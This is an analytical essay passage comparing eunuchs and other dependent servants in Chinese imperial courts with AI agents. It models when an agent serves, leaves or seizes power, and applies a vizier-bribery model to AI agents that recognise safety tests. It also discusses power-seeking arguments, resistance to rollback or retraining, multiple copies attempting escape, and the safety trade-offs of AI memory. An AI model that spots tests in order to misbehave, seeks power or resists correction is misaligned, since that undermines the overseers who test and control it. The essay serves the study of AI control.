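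The choice made sense for Dezong, since an officer had cheated him and the eunuchs had not. But he had lifted the most important restriction, and later emperors inherited commanders they had not chosen and could not easily dismiss. Eunuchs probably murdered the emperor Xianzong in 820, and a group of them murdered Jingzong in the winter of 826–827. The eunuch generals then killed Jingzong's murderers, along with the prince they had picked, and enthroned Jingzong's brother Wenzong. Dale cites a count by the historian Shih-shan Henry Tsai, who found that eunuchs helped select seven of the last eight Tang emperors. The rule that eunuchs could not take the throne themselves protected the dynasty, but it did not stop them from killing the emperor they served or choosing his successor.

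Emperor Wenzong tried to get rid of the eunuchs. He and two advisers, Li Xun and Zheng Zhu, played them against each other. They promoted Qiu Shiliang to weaken the most powerful eunuch, whom they then had poisoned. Zheng was to bring soldiers from his province to kill the rest at the poisoned man's funeral. According to the chronicles, Li struck early because he did not want to share the credit.

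On 14 December 835 an officer announced at court that sweet dew, a sign of heaven's favour, had fallen on a pomegranate tree behind a guard office. Wenzong sent Qiu and the other leading eunuchs to look. Li had hidden armed men there, but a gust of wind lifted the curtain and exposed them, and the eunuchs ran back to the emperor. They put him in a litter and carried him into the inner palace while Li clung to the side, until a eunuch knocked him down. The eunuchs then shut the gates and sent out the Shence Army, which killed well over a thousand people, including two chief ministers who had known nothing about the plot.

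The plan failed partly through haste and bad luck, but Wenzong had few better options. The eunuchs he wanted to remove controlled the only strong force in the capital, so his advisers had to rely on guards, police and new recruits. The eunuchs also seized the emperor within minutes, and everyone else had to obey orders issued in his name. Wenzong later complained that earlier captive rulers had answered to powerful lords, while he answered to his own household slaves. Only a provincial governor with his own army restrained Qiu somewhat, by publicly accusing the eunuchs and threatening to march on the capital.

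When Qiu retired in 843, he supposedly told his fellow eunuchs to keep the emperor busy with amusements and away from books and scholars. The officials who wrote the histories may have invented this speech, since they had strong motives to do so and it closely matches their own theory of eunuch power. It is much harder to dismiss the eunuchs' command of the army and the massacre of 835 as products of the officials' prejudice.

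### The Ming: how a ban gave way to the need for clerks

The founder of the Ming dynasty, the Hongwu emperor (1368–1398), knew this history. In 1384 he reportedly hung an iron sign over a palace gate forbidding eunuchs to take part in government on pain of beheading. He is also said to have forbidden them to learn to read. Dale reports that their number still grew from about a hundred to more than 400 during his reign.

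Four years before he put up the sign, Hongwu had executed his chief minister for treason and abolished the office for good. All the business of the empire then came to him. In eight days of 1384 he received 1,660 reports, more than 200 a day. Hongwu was unusually hard-working and coped. His rules required every later emperor to handle the same work without a chief minister, although most had neither the energy nor the inclination.

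Hongwu's grandson succeeded him and was strict with the eunuchs. Hongwu's fourth son, later the Yongle emperor, rebelled and took the throne in 1402. Tsai told Newswise that palace eunuchs helped him. Many officials regarded Yongle as a usurper, so he needed servants who owed their position to him. He gave eunuchs diplomatic missions, fleets and military posts, and in 1420 he put them in charge of a new secret police. The sign banning eunuchs from government still hung at the gate, but the ban was no longer enforced.

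In 1426 Yongle's grandson, the Xuande emperor, opened a palace school where scholars from the Hanlin Academy, the court's leading centre of learning, taught a few hundred eunuch boys to read and write. This removed the barrier of illiteracy, and the emperor did so because he wanted clerks. By then, officials called grand secretaries were helping with the paperwork, and a typical report passed through these hands:

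1. An official sent a report to the palace, where eunuchs received it.
2. The grand secretaries read it and attached a slip with a suggested reply.
3. The emperor wrote his decision on the report in red ink, usually copying or adapting the slip.
4. He did this himself for a few reports. Eunuchs from an office called the Directorate of Ceremonial copied out the rest.
5. The report went to the ministries, which treated the words in red as the emperor's command.

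Eunuchs had become clerks without anyone deciding that they should govern. An attentive emperor could check what they had written, but if he stopped paying attention, they could change a suggested reply or hold back a report. Ministers could do little about it, since some later emperors went years without meeting them.

Wang Zhen was the first to show how much power this position could bring. He had looked after the young Zhengtong emperor, who came to the throne in 1435 at the age of seven and called him "teacher". Tsai thinks such childhood bonds explain much of Chinese eunuchs' influence. Wang headed the Directorate of Ceremonial, but the emperor's grandmother and three old grand secretaries restrained him. She died in 1442, and Wang is said to have taken down the iron sign that year.

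In 1449 Wang encouraged the emperor, now 21, to lead an army against the Mongols. The Mongols destroyed the army at Tumu and captured the emperor. Wang died there, perhaps killed by a Chinese officer. Chroniclers claim that he had changed the route to keep the soldiers from trampling crops on his own land. This may be slander, but nobody doubts that the emperor trusted him and that he favoured the expedition. Wang did the emperor immense harm, but he seems to have remained loyal in his own way. The emperor thought so too, and after regaining the throne in 1457 he built a shrine in Wang's memory.

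Wei Zhongxian rose to power two centuries after the sign first went up. He was a gambler with a wife and daughter, and reportedly had himself castrated to escape his debts. In the palace he allied himself with the wet nurse of the future Tianqi emperor, who came to the throne in 1620 at age 14. Wei could not read, but the emperor appointed him to the office that wrote the replies in red, where colleagues read the documents to him. The official history also says that he brought business to the emperor when the emperor was absorbed in carpentry, and that the emperor told Wei to deal with it.

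Wei also took over the secret police. In 1624 the official Yang Lian accused him of 24 crimes, and the following year Wei had Yang and several allies arrested and tortured to death. Officials across the country then built shrines to Wei while he was still alive. But his control of the documents and the police depended on the Tianqi emperor's support. When Tianqi died in 1627, his brother dismissed Wei within about three months, and Wei hanged himself.

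### Substitutes for family

Eunuchs could not father children, but some gained heirs by adoption. In 135 the Han emperor Shun let eunuchs pass noble titles to adopted sons. He owed them a favour, since a group of eunuchs had put him on the throne ten years earlier. One eunuch of that time, Cao Teng, adopted a boy whose son, Cao Cao, became the most powerful general in China. The bar on eunuchs becoming emperor did not extend to their adopted descendants, and in 220 Cao Cao's son deposed the last Han emperor and founded a new dynasty.

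From 791, the Tang allowed senior eunuchs to adopt one son each, but some adopted far more. Yang Fugong, who helped to enthrone an emperor in 888, placed adopted sons in command of provincial armies. When the emperor dismissed him, Yang complained in a letter that the emperor was an ungrateful pupil. In Byzantium, Leo VI legalized adoption by eunuchs around 900. According to Guilland, he reasoned that people, not nature, had deprived these men of children, so the law should compensate them.

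A large eunuch household could become a political faction, but eunuchs also found allies outside it. Some of Wei's officials called themselves his adopted sons and grandsons, although they had living parents and careers of their own. They needed a patron at court, and he needed people to run the ministries. Such alliances were not always harmful. From 1572 to 1582, the grand secretary Zhang Juzheng governed with the support of Feng Bao, the head of the Directorate of Ceremonial. Zhang drafted the replies and Feng had them copied out in red, and historians regard the period as one of the dynasty's best run.

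Adopted relatives could also turn against the throne under the Ming, but with less success. In 1461 Cao Qin, the adopted son of a eunuch commander, attacked the palace in Beijing with a few hundred men because he feared that the emperor was about to purge the Cao family. The guards kept the gates shut, and generals with no ties to the family defeated him by the end of the day.

### The Qing: where control largely held

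The Manchus, who founded the Qing dynasty, came from the northeast and took Beijing in 1644. They believed, with some reason, that eunuchs had helped to ruin the Ming. Dale reports that the eunuch in charge of Beijing's garrison had opened a gate to the rebel army that captured the city. But Wang Cheng'en, a eunuch who had lived under the same system of dependence, had hanged himself alongside the last Ming emperor.

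The Qing dynasty employed at most about 3,300 eunuchs, compared with 70,000 in the late Ming palace. In its first three years it barred them from court audiences and from handling the income of imperial estates. It placed them under the Imperial Household Department, which was staffed by bondservants, hereditary servants of the ruling house who were not castrated and had families. The Qing therefore relied on men with children to supervise the eunuchs, although the usual argument for employing eunuchs is that childless men are easier to trust.

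The young Shunzhi emperor soon weakened these restrictions. He wanted support against the Manchu princes, so in 1653 he abolished the department and created thirteen offices in which eunuchs and bondservants shared control. When he died in 1661, the four regents for his son closed these offices and restored the department, citing a will in which he regretted his decision. Many scholars think the regents forged the will. The regents could reverse the change because the bondservants were still there to take the work back.

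That son, the Kangxi emperor, reigned until 1722. He joked with his personal eunuchs but said he never let them discuss politics. He also had officials send him sealed reports, which he answered himself in red ink. Late in life, when illness had disabled his right hand, he wrote with his left and said he would let nobody write for him. His successor appointed a council of Manchu and Chinese officials to help with drafting. Eunuchs still carried documents but did not write the replies, though Dale mentions one, the head of the office that passed on reports, who took part in the struggle over Kangxi's succession.

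Palace rules also prohibited gambling, heavy drinking and friendships with officials. The Qianlong emperor (1736–1795) saw no need for most eunuchs to recognise more than a few characters. Supervisors beat eunuchs for small mistakes and punished whole groups for one member's offence. The court treated attempted suicide as a crime.

Even so, the rules failed to isolate the eunuchs. Many sent money to their families and met them at a palace gate. They gambled and smoked opium at night, found substitute relatives among their fellow servants, and paid into associations that would house them in temples when they retired. Some ran away repeatedly. Under the Jiaqing emperor (1796–1820), more of them left for the households of princes, who also employed eunuchs, so these men could find work elsewhere after all. Palace records may exaggerate the disorder, because clerks mostly wrote about eunuchs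 when something had gone wrong.

The rulers also needed their servants more than the rules suggested. Kutcher (2010), in *Unspoken Collusions*, found that police and household officials grew more lenient with eunuchs at the Yuanming yuan, Qianlong's favourite palace, because eunuchs were in short supply and the court wanted to keep the young ones. Qianlong quietly approved, although historians had described him as a harsh disciplinarian. As a result, according to Kutcher's *Eunuch and Emperor in the Great Age of Qing Rule*, eunuchs bought houses, lived on their own and had romantic relationships outside the palace, though they never gained the political power of their Ming predecessors. Dale likewise finds that few Qing eunuchs had real political influence and that most never got near the emperor. The Qing largely kept its eunuchs out of government even though it failed to keep them dependent.

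Strict rules did not make the eunuchs harmless. In 1813 eunuchs who belonged to a rebel sect let its fighters into the Forbidden City, where princes and guards defeated them. The eunuchs needed only to know the gates and have friends outside to let them in.

After 1861 the empress dowager Cixi ruled for two child emperors in turn. As a woman and a regent she had no formal place in government, so she relied on favourites and relaxed the rules for them. In 1869 she sent one of them, An Dehai, to supervise the imperial textile factory at Nanjing, a job that had belonged to bondservants. He travelled down the Grand Canal under imperial flags, demanding bribes along the way. Provincial officials arrested him, and he and six other eunuchs were soon executed. Cixi had suspended the restrictions, but officials who did not depend on her eunuchs could still enforce them.

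### Which difference mattered most

All these courts relied on eunuchs, who could not have children or become emperor. Their power still varied greatly from court to court, so those two limits cannot explain the difference. The work each court gave them fits the differences in power better.

| Court | Troops closest to the ruler | Ruler's written replies | The furthest eunuchs went |
|---|---|---|---|
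| Late Rome | Mostly officers who were not eunuchs | Officials drafted them | Controlled access and sold favours |
| Tang, after 783 | Eunuch commanders | Officials drafted them, and eunuchs carried papers | Killed and chose emperors |
| Ming | Generals and eunuchs | Eunuchs copied out most of them | Governed in an emperor's name |
| Qing | Manchu and other hereditary soldiers | The emperor wrote them, or a council drafted them | Gained wealth, and a few became influential favourites |

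Many historians have instead blamed weak or very young emperors, but this is only part of the explanation. Wang Zhen and Wei Zhongxian both served boys, and the Qing had three capable adult rulers in a row from the 1660s to the 1790s. But Dezong was a grown man when he handed over the palace army, and Yongle, one of the most forceful rulers in Chinese history, gave eunuchs their first great offices under the Ming. Dale cites the historian Robert Crawford, who traced Ming eunuch power mainly to the emperors' need for a check on their officials. During Cixi's regency the emperors were also children, and she ignored the rules, yet her favourites had neither an army nor the right to issue commands in the emperor's name. A ruler's attention probably affected whether eunuchs used their positions well or badly, while the positions limited the damage they could do.

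The Qing could keep eunuchs out of these positions because it had other people to fill them. Hongwu, the Ming founder, had forbidden eunuchs to govern and abolished the chief minister's office, which left his successors with more work than they could do and nobody they trusted to do it. His ban lasted only until they needed help. The Manchus brought their bondservants and hereditary soldiers with them, so they could easily keep eunuchs in menial jobs. The Qing is only one dynasty, though, and its rulers had the Ming example to frighten them. Relying on bondservants also had its problems, as some grew rich from the offices they managed.

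The end of the Tang shows how badly a replacement can go wrong. In 903 the warlord Zhu Quanzhong killed hundreds of eunuchs and ended their control of the palace army. This left the emperor with no force near him except Zhu's. Zhu had him murdered the next year and took the throne himself in 907, which no eunuch could have done.

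## Working out when a dependent agent stays loyal

Tang and Qing emperors made their eunuchs dependent in much the same way, but only the Tang eunuchs murdered emperors. A little arithmetic helps explain the difference by separating what an agent lacks from what its job gives it access to.

### Serving, leaving or seizing

Suppose an agent can keep serving, leave, or try to seize what its principal controls. Continued service is worth L to it, and its outside option is worth O. A seizure succeeds with probability p. Success is worth W, and the agent ends up with F if it fails. The agent keeps serving as long as two conditions hold:

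- L ≥ O
- L ≥ pW + (1 − p)F

This is only an illustration with invented numbers, and it assumes that the agent knows the odds and does whatever is worth most to it. It therefore shows only when the agent gains by serving, and loyalty is more than that. Wang Cheng'en, who hanged himself alongside the last Ming emperor, stayed loyal when he had nothing left to gain from service, but a ruler who relies on dependence alone cannot count on such loyalty.

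Suppose service is worth L = 10 to the agent, leaving is worth O = 6, a successful seizure W = 100 and a failed one F = 0. Service is better than leaving. If a seizure succeeds with probability p, attempting one is worth 100p on average, which is better than service once p exceeds 0.10. If the ruler takes away the agent's savings and contacts, O falls to 0 and the agent can no longer afford to leave. The threshold for seizure stays at 0.10, because O doesn't affect the choice between serving and seizing.

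Denial often makes service worse too, since an agent that can keep nothing gains less from serving. If L falls to 4, seizure becomes the better choice once p exceeds 0.04. An agent with a 7 percent chance of success, which would have kept serving before, now rebels. Harsher denial therefore keeps this agent in service only if it also lowers p to 0.04 or less. It may do so by keeping the agent away from weapons and other officers, but the ruler could do that without making the agent poorer.

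A change of ruler can suddenly lower L. If the heir brings his own favourites and service is worth only 2, the threshold drops to 0.02. If the ruler plans a purge, as the Bahriyya believed Turanshah did in 1250, service may be worth no more than a failed coup, and then any chance of success is enough to make a coup worthwhile.

| Situation (W = 100, F = 0) | L | O | Seizure pays once p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
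| Good service, somewhere to go | 10 | 6 | 0.10 |
| Good service, nowhere to go | 10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Harsher denial | 4 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Harsher denial, then a new ruler | 2 | 0 | 0.02 |
| New ruler, but the agent can still leave | 2 | 6 | 0.06 |

As the last row shows, an outside option can protect the ruler. An unhappy agent that can leave will do so unless its chance of seizing power exceeds 0.06, whereas one that cannot leave will try to seize power at any chance above 0.02. Cutting off escape therefore backfires against an agent that would otherwise have left quietly. It helps if the agent could use the outside option as a refuge after a failed attempt, because the refuge raises F from 0 to 6 and lowers the threshold in the first row from 0.10 to about 0.04.

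Greater responsibility raises p. When Dezong gave eunuchs command of the palace army, they had a much better chance of killing an emperor and surviving, even if they owned little. If a promotion raises p from 0.03 to 0.15, service has to be worth at least 15 to keep the agent from rebelling. Better pay might make it worth that much, but denial makes service worth less.

### Why an able agent is cheaper to buy

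So far p has been a number out of nowhere. Egorov and Sonin (2026), in *The Political Economics of Non-democracy*, explain how it depends on what the agent knows, using a simple version of a model they published in 2011. A ruler relies on a vizier, the chief minister of a Muslim court, to judge how dangerous an enemy is. The game runs as follows:

1. An enemy challenges the ruler. The enemy is weak with probability θ and strong with probability 1 − θ.
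2. The vizier forms a view. He always recognises a strong enemy. He recognises a weak one with probability λ, which measures his competence, and otherwise mistakes it for a strong one.
3. The vizier can stay loyal for his usual wage, which counts as zero, or betray the ruler for a bribe b.
4. The ruler falls only if the enemy is strong and the vizier betrays him. The vizier then collects b. If the enemy turns out to be weak, the ruler survives and punishes the traitor, who loses c.

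A vizier who sees a weak enemy never betrays, because he knows the plot would fail. One who sees a strong enemy may be mistaken, and the probability that he is right is (1 − θ) / (1 − θ + θ(1 − λ)). Weighing the bribe against the punishment, he betrays if

b > c(1 − λ) × θ / (1 − θ)

The right-hand side shrinks as λ grows. Suppose half of all enemies are weak and the vizier loses 100 if punished. A vizier who recognises half of the weak enemies will betray only for a bribe above 50. That threshold falls to 10 for a vizier who recognises nine in ten, and to zero for one who never errs.

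The able vizier is no greedier than the others, but he asks for less because he runs less risk. When he thinks an enemy is strong, he is right 91 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for a vizier who mistakes half the weak enemies for strong ones. He is also tempted less often, because he recognises more enemies as weak. These missed temptations do not protect the ruler, since only strong enemies can win and every vizier in the model recognises those.

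Harsher punishment doesn't solve the problem. A ruler who has lost power cannot punish anyone, so the threat deters a vizier only as far as he expects the ruler to survive. Doubling the punishment raises the bribe needed to turn the less able vizier from 50 to 100 and the able one from 10 to 20, but the infallible one still betrays for any bribe. Egorov and Sonin contrast this with a company, where a court can enforce a contract even after the boss has gone.

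The ruler has to choose between an able vizier, who spares him from fighting harmless enemies, and a mediocre one, who is harder to bribe. In the 2011 version, weak and vulnerable rulers choose the mediocre one. In *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, Egorov and Sonin (2026) add that repression makes rulers even more likely to do so, because it gives them more to lose.

Evidence from China fits the trade-off fairly well. The survey by Egorov and Sonin cites research finding that the Cultural Revolution purged the most competent members of the elite and replaced them with mediocre ones. An analysis of 12,000 military appointments found that the regime gave more weight to political loyalty and less to combat experience when it worried more about threats at home. But another study found that the Communist Party avoided the problem after Mao through job rotation and promotion, while a fourth found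 that nepotism still mattered a great deal at the top. None of these studies measures what it would have cost to buy anyone. In The Moscow Times' *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (2013), one of the model's two creators called it a "toy model", useful for a rough idea of how things work but often impractical for precise estimates.

The same reasoning may apply to AI agents that can recognise a safety test. Developers sometimes test an agent by offering it a fake opportunity to misbehave. The model's formula stays the same if fake opportunities replace weak enemies. If half of the opportunities are fake, an agent that detects 90 percent of the fakes would misbehave for a fifth of the gain needed to tempt an agent that detects only half of them. Raising the share of fakes from 50 to 90 percent makes the gain needed to tempt the first agent nine times as large. But no number of tests deters an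 agent that always recognises them. The formula also assumes that the agent weighs gains against penalties, which AI agents may not do.

### What the agent can expect after the ruler falls

Egorov and Sonin's simple version ends with the ruler's fall, but a subordinate may have a career after that. *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates* (Zakharov, 2016) models a dictatorship over many periods. In each period the subordinate chooses how loyal to be, which determines the dictator's chance of surviving, and a subordinate without a job may find one under the next dictator. In the model, less competent subordinates are more loyal. Dictators who value economic performance therefore hire more competent subordinates and rule for a shorter time, while those who care more about the future hire incompetent ones more often. As a result, long reigns don't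 produce better economies.

A job under the next ruler is part of O, and the present ruler can do little about it. He can confiscate a minister's land, but the minister keeps his skill, and the next ruler may need it. An AI agent's skill lies mostly in the model's weights. Even if a company deletes the agent's notes and cancels its credentials, a stolen copy of the model will be just as useful to the thief.

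Soldiers can also be disloyal by doing nothing. Paine (2022) argues in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* that rulers fear competent armies mainly because such armies often survive a change of regime intact. Even if they would never stage a coup, they have little reason to defend the ruler against a rebellion unless it threatens the whole elite. The free commanders who stood by while the Bahriyya killed Turanshah fit this pattern. My simple condition would not cover them, since they seized nothing and risked little. An AI agent that obeys whoever holds the right password would fail its principal in the same way, even without a motive.

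Pantoja, Gehlbach and Luo (2025) go further in *Relational Contracts and the Theory of Autocracy* and let the agent become the ruler. They point out that a dictator may treat resignation as betrayal and punish it with death or prison, so seizing power is often the agent's only real outside option. No court enforces the dictator's promises, but in their model the threat of a coup does. An agent too weak to threaten its ruler therefore has no way to make him keep his word.

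Their summary in the American Economic Association's *Models of Autocracy* (2026) adds that able agents gain more from a coup because they are better at preventing the next one. Ability therefore raises W as well as p. Raising W from 100 to 200 lowers the threshold for the well-treated agent from 0.10 to 0.05.

Gehlbach's *Dictators and Their Viziers, Absent and Present* gives three examples of how rulers respond. Idi Amin of Uganda had no regular right-hand man and often served as his own defence minister. Stalin relied on Molotov, who was competent enough to be useful but less able than Trotsky. Atatürk was so able that he could risk having a gifted deputy, İsmet İnönü, who later succeeded him as president of Turkey.

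A company could copy Amin by not delegating sensitive work to AI agents, or copy Stalin by giving such work to a weaker model. Either way, the company gives up some of the help it wanted. Atatürk's solution requires a principal who can keep up with the agent, which gets harder as AI agents improve.

### Would an AI agent want what denial withholds?

Viziers and generals want office, money and safety, but Kolt doubted that rewards would change how AI agents pursue their goals. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro had argued earlier, in 2008, that a capable AI system would seek resources whatever its makers had built it to do, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the argument in 2012. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, explains it with an imaginary AI agent whose only goal is to make paperclips. The agent will make none if someone switches it off,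 and fewer if someone changes its goal. With more resources it can make more. Survival, unchanged goals and resources would help with almost any other aim too, so Bostrom expected many intelligent agents to pursue them, a tendency philosophers call instrumental convergence.

*Institutional AI* (2026) applies the argument to an agent that only calculates the digits of π, which would still have a reason to acquire unlimited physical resources. It adds that a system whose goals reach beyond its next training update might seek power to avoid modification or shutdown.

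If an AI agent wants resources, denying them gives the principal some hold over it, but also gives the agent a reason to take them. If it doesn't want them, it is less likely to seize them, but by Emerson's definition it doesn't depend on whoever supplies them. A designer cannot assume both that an agent wants resources enough to be dependent and that it would never try to take them.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, thinks Bostrom moves too quickly from what would help an agent to what the agent will do. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even if it were safe, because Thorstad also cares about other people's welfare, fairness and the law. Someone who predicts that AI agents will disempower humanity has to show that they would care very little about such things. Thorstad asked GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent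 computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer quickly, and to say whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This answer is weak evidence about what an agent would do if it had the means and nobody had asked it a moral question.

Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to give the argument a mathematical basis in 2021. In one of their examples, an agent can enter a smaller room, enter a larger one, or shut down for good. Each place carries a reward. Of all the ways to rearrange the rewards among the places, at least as many favour the larger room as the smaller one, and at least as many favour either room as shutdown. With more places to go, the agent is more likely to have one that holds the best reward.

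Thorstad replies that counting arrangements reveals little about which ones training will produce. There are far more ways to harm an old lady at a crossing than to help her, but a decent person doesn't help her by luck. Thorstad also replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a huge network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. Turner's method of counting then implies that most agents would go there. If that seems absurd, the count is also a poor reason to expect agents to resist shutdown.

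Tarsney defends part of the argument by asking what an agent with randomly chosen goals would do. He treats an agent as more powerful when it can bring about a wider range of outcomes. Such an agent does tend to choose more power, but this often fails to predict its behaviour, because in many pairs of options neither clearly gives more power. An agent that finds most outcomes good mainly wants protection from the few terrible ones, while one that finds most outcomes bad wants the power to bring about the few it likes.

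The prediction is firmer when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power. According to Tarsney, most agents would find that tempting unless they already had very good prospects without it (a high L) or would lose a great deal by trying. Harsh denial lowers L. Tarsney doesn't claim that real AI agents have random goals, and leaves open that training could make them averse to power.

Some people expect L to be negligible whatever the principal offers. A reader replying to *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* guessed that such AI systems would value their best peaceful alternative at "very close to zero", because their values would hardly overlap with ours. If L and F were both zero, any chance of success would make seizure worthwhile, and only barriers that lower p would protect the principal. The disagreement is about what values training gives a model, which neither a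 theorem about random goals nor a conversation with GPT-4o can settle.

### How AI agents differ from soldiers and eunuchs

Egypt's commanders turned public land into family endowments in large part for their children. AI agents have no children, but this only partly weakens the comparison, because eunuchs had none either and some still sought power and adopted heirs. An AI system that helps to build its successor might also try to pass on its goals, if Bostrom is right that agents try to preserve them.

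Training weakens the comparison more. A sultan could drill a boy for eight years but had little control over what the grown man would want. Developers shape a model's values directly, if imperfectly. If they make it care about doing its work well, L is high however little the agent owns. They might also train it to serve an office instead of a person, so that its loyalty survives a change of principal. The Turks' loyalty to al-Mu'tasim did not survive one. In either case, the agent would be loyal because of its training, not because of what it was denied.

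Training can also go wrong. Thorstad describes an agent, rewarded for having few dry tomatoes in view, that learned to put a bucket over its head. Thorstad considers such failures far too small to show that AI agents would try to take over, and thinks broader training makes these failures less likely. Even so, while a sultan knew roughly what his soldiers wanted, developers still find it difficult to tell what a model is pursuing, so a principal may not know how large L is.

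There is less research on copying and rollback, so the following points are inferred from how the technology works. Operators can run many copies of one model, so a principal can expose a copy to a thousand staged temptations before trusting the model with real work, which no sultan could do. But copying also makes punishment less effective. If an agent is pursuing some result in the world, deleting one copy does little to prevent that result as long as others carry on. More copies also mean more attempts. If each attempt had a 2 percent chance of success and 50 copies tried independently, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 64 percent. Real attempts would not be independent, since a principal who caught one copy would check the others. Copies that share their training and their principal also resemble a regiment like the Bahriyya, which makes the comparison stronger in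 this respect.

A company can roll an AI agent back to an earlier version, which no sultan could do with a Mamluk. This weakens the comparison, because a seizure is worth less to the agent if the principal can undo it. However, rollback works only while the principal still controls the computers, just as a ruler can punish a traitor only while he still rules. It also cannot recover money or documents that have already left the company. An agent that wants to keep its goals would have reason to resist rollback or retraining. If it expects to be retrained however well it behaves, it has less to gain from serving loyally, as did the Mamluks who expected Turanshah to purge them.

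An AI agent may not care what happens to it, and this difference is the hardest to assess. Aqtay wanted to stay alive and to have Alexandria. An agent indifferent to its own future would not seize power to save itself, which weakens the comparison. But it would not fear losing its place either, so the principal could not use its dependence to control it. It might still care about something else, such as publishing one secret document. A Mamluk plotter needed weapons, allies and a way to survive the coup, whereas this agent would need only brief access to the document, and the threat of being deleted afterwards would not stop it.

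## Withholding memory: how it is done and what persists anyway

There is no historical test of keeping subordinates dependent by erasing their memories, because a sultan could take away a Mamluk's land but not what he remembered. The operator of an AI agent can restart it each day with its memory cleared, but this removes less than one might expect. Since 2024, the big AI companies have instead given their assistants more memory.

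### Which memories a wipe removes

Psychologists distinguish episodic memory (events a person took part in) from semantic memory (facts) and procedural memory (skills). DeChant applies the distinction to AI. An agent's facts and skills are in the model's weights, while its episodes are in stored files. An operator who withholds persistent memory therefore removes the episodes but leaves the facts and skills intact.

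In some newer designs, the model and its memory are not clearly separate. *Memory for Large Language Models* (Zhoubian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts the memory inside a model by whether it forms a separate store, whether it can change while the model is in use, and how long its influence lasts. Designs such as Titans adjust some of the model's parameters during use. If the operator saves the adjusted parameters, the agent's past becomes part of the model, and there is no separate file to delete.

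### Four degrees of restriction

The strictest way to withhold memory is to start each session fresh, carrying over only the trained model. Engineers call an agent run this way stateless. It has no stored memory where an attacker could plant instructions. *DriftGuard* (2026), a paper on detecting corrupted memories, lists attacks that create a lasting memory with a single tool call or stay inactive until a later session. The security researchers Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan, quoted by Willison, write, "Stateful systems can't forget attacks." A fresh session can also help the work. When a model gets stuck in a loop over a bug, Willison opens a new chat to clear the bad context.

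Withholding memory burdens users, who have to repeat any fact from an earlier chat that they want the assistant to use. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the 2026 announcement of a new memory system for ChatGPT, gives the example of a question about flash equipment for underwater photography. Without memory, ChatGPT produces a general checklist. With memory, it names a part that fits the user's own camera and housing. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* gives OpenAI's test scores, which rose between 2025 and 2026 from 67.9 to 82.8 percent for recalling facts and from 55.3 to 71.3 percent for following preferences. These scores compare an older memory system with a newer one, so they don't measure what memory adds over having none.

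A looser design gives the agent a separate memory for each project. The agent can build on earlier work for one client without bringing it into another client's files, and a leak or a planted instruction stays within the project. Within a project, the agent can still accumulate a history, including when people check its work. Users have to restate their general preferences for each project, but some want the restriction. Willison wanted to control which old conversations could influence a new one, and had asked for project-only memory months before ChatGPT offered it in August 2025.

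The third option is a memory that spans all the agent's work but that users can read and edit. How much this protects them depends on how much they can see. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* promises a list of short files, one per topic, that contains everything Claude remembers. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* warns that ChatGPT's memory summary may omit details that ChatGPT can still use. Companies can also have reasons to hide a memory. Willison quotes Mikhail Parakhin, who worked on Microsoft's Bing, recalling that the team first meant to let people see their profiles but hid them after users objected to entries such as "Has narcissistic tendencies".

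Keeping an agent's readable memory short seems to make it only slightly less useful. In *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues planted made-up secret codes in old conversations and then tried to get agents to reveal them. When the agents stored users' messages in full, the researchers recovered about 70 percent of the codes. When the agents stored only key facts, the researchers recovered just under 30 percent. The share of ordinary questions about the user that the agents answered correctly fell only from 57 to 52 percent with one model and from 59 to 54 percent with another.

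In the loosest arrangement the agent manages its own memory. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Pensieve Paradigm*, trained a family of models called StateLM to do this while working through long texts. The model repeats four steps:

1. It searches for a relevant passage.
2. It reads the passage.
3. It writes the important facts in a notebook.
4. It deletes the passage from its context window, which leaves room for the next one.

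On questions about long chat histories, the smallest StateLM scored 59 percent, against 40 for the standard model of the same size, and the largest scored 64 against 54. The gap was far wider on BrowseComp-Plus, a test of research across many documents, where the best StateLM reached about 52 percent and standard models about 5, partly because the material was on average more than four times as long as the standard models could take in at once. Because StateLM's notebook lasts for only one task, the results show how much an agent gains by managing its own notes but provide little evidence about the value of remembering from one week to the next.

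### The case for restriction

DeChant gives four reasons to worry about agents with episodic memory. The first is deception. An agent can simply deny everything without any memory, but to keep up a complicated lie it has to track what it did and what it told people. In an experiment DeChant cites, researchers put GPT-4 under pressure to break the law in a simulation, and it deceived people about three times as often when it had a scratchpad for its reasoning. But a scratchpad is a crude memory that lasts one session, so this is only indirect evidence about agents that remember for months.

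The second risk is the knowledge that agents retain. A household robot could let one family member spy on another, a company could collect commercial information through agents it rents out, and a government could search agents' memories for signs of political organising.

An agent that remembers its past also has greater situational awareness, the ability to connect what it knows about the world with its own circumstances. It might learn when safety audits usually happen and get better at spotting staged temptations. By Egorov and Sonin's formula, a smaller gain is enough to tempt an agent that weighs gains against penalties when it recognises more of these fakes. Wiping its memory of earlier tests helps keep it from getting better at spotting them.

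The fourth risk is unpredictability, since nobody can know in advance what an agent will experience or how it will use that experience. DeChant imagines a robot that sees its owner fetch sugar from the neighbour's apartment. When later asked to bake cookies, the robot walks into the neighbour's apartment for sugar, not realising that the owner had asked permission. In a milder case from real use, ChatGPT became too flattering in 2025, and OpenAI acknowledged, in a statement quoted by Willison, that memory had made the flattery worse for some users, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

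Despite these risks, DeChant does not propose abolishing memory. The recommendation is to build it on four principles:

1. People can interpret the memories, either directly or through reliable summaries and answers to questions.
2. Users can add and delete memories.
3. Memories sit in a format that users can detach from the rest of the system.
4. The agent cannot edit its memories once it has formed them.

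The last principle is to protect an agent's record from changes by the agent itself. If its reward depends on what its memory shows, changing the memory may be easier than doing the work. StateLM breaks this principle because it gets its results by deleting parts of its own history. A designer could keep both the results and a protected record by storing a complete log out of the model's reach and letting the model edit only a working copy.

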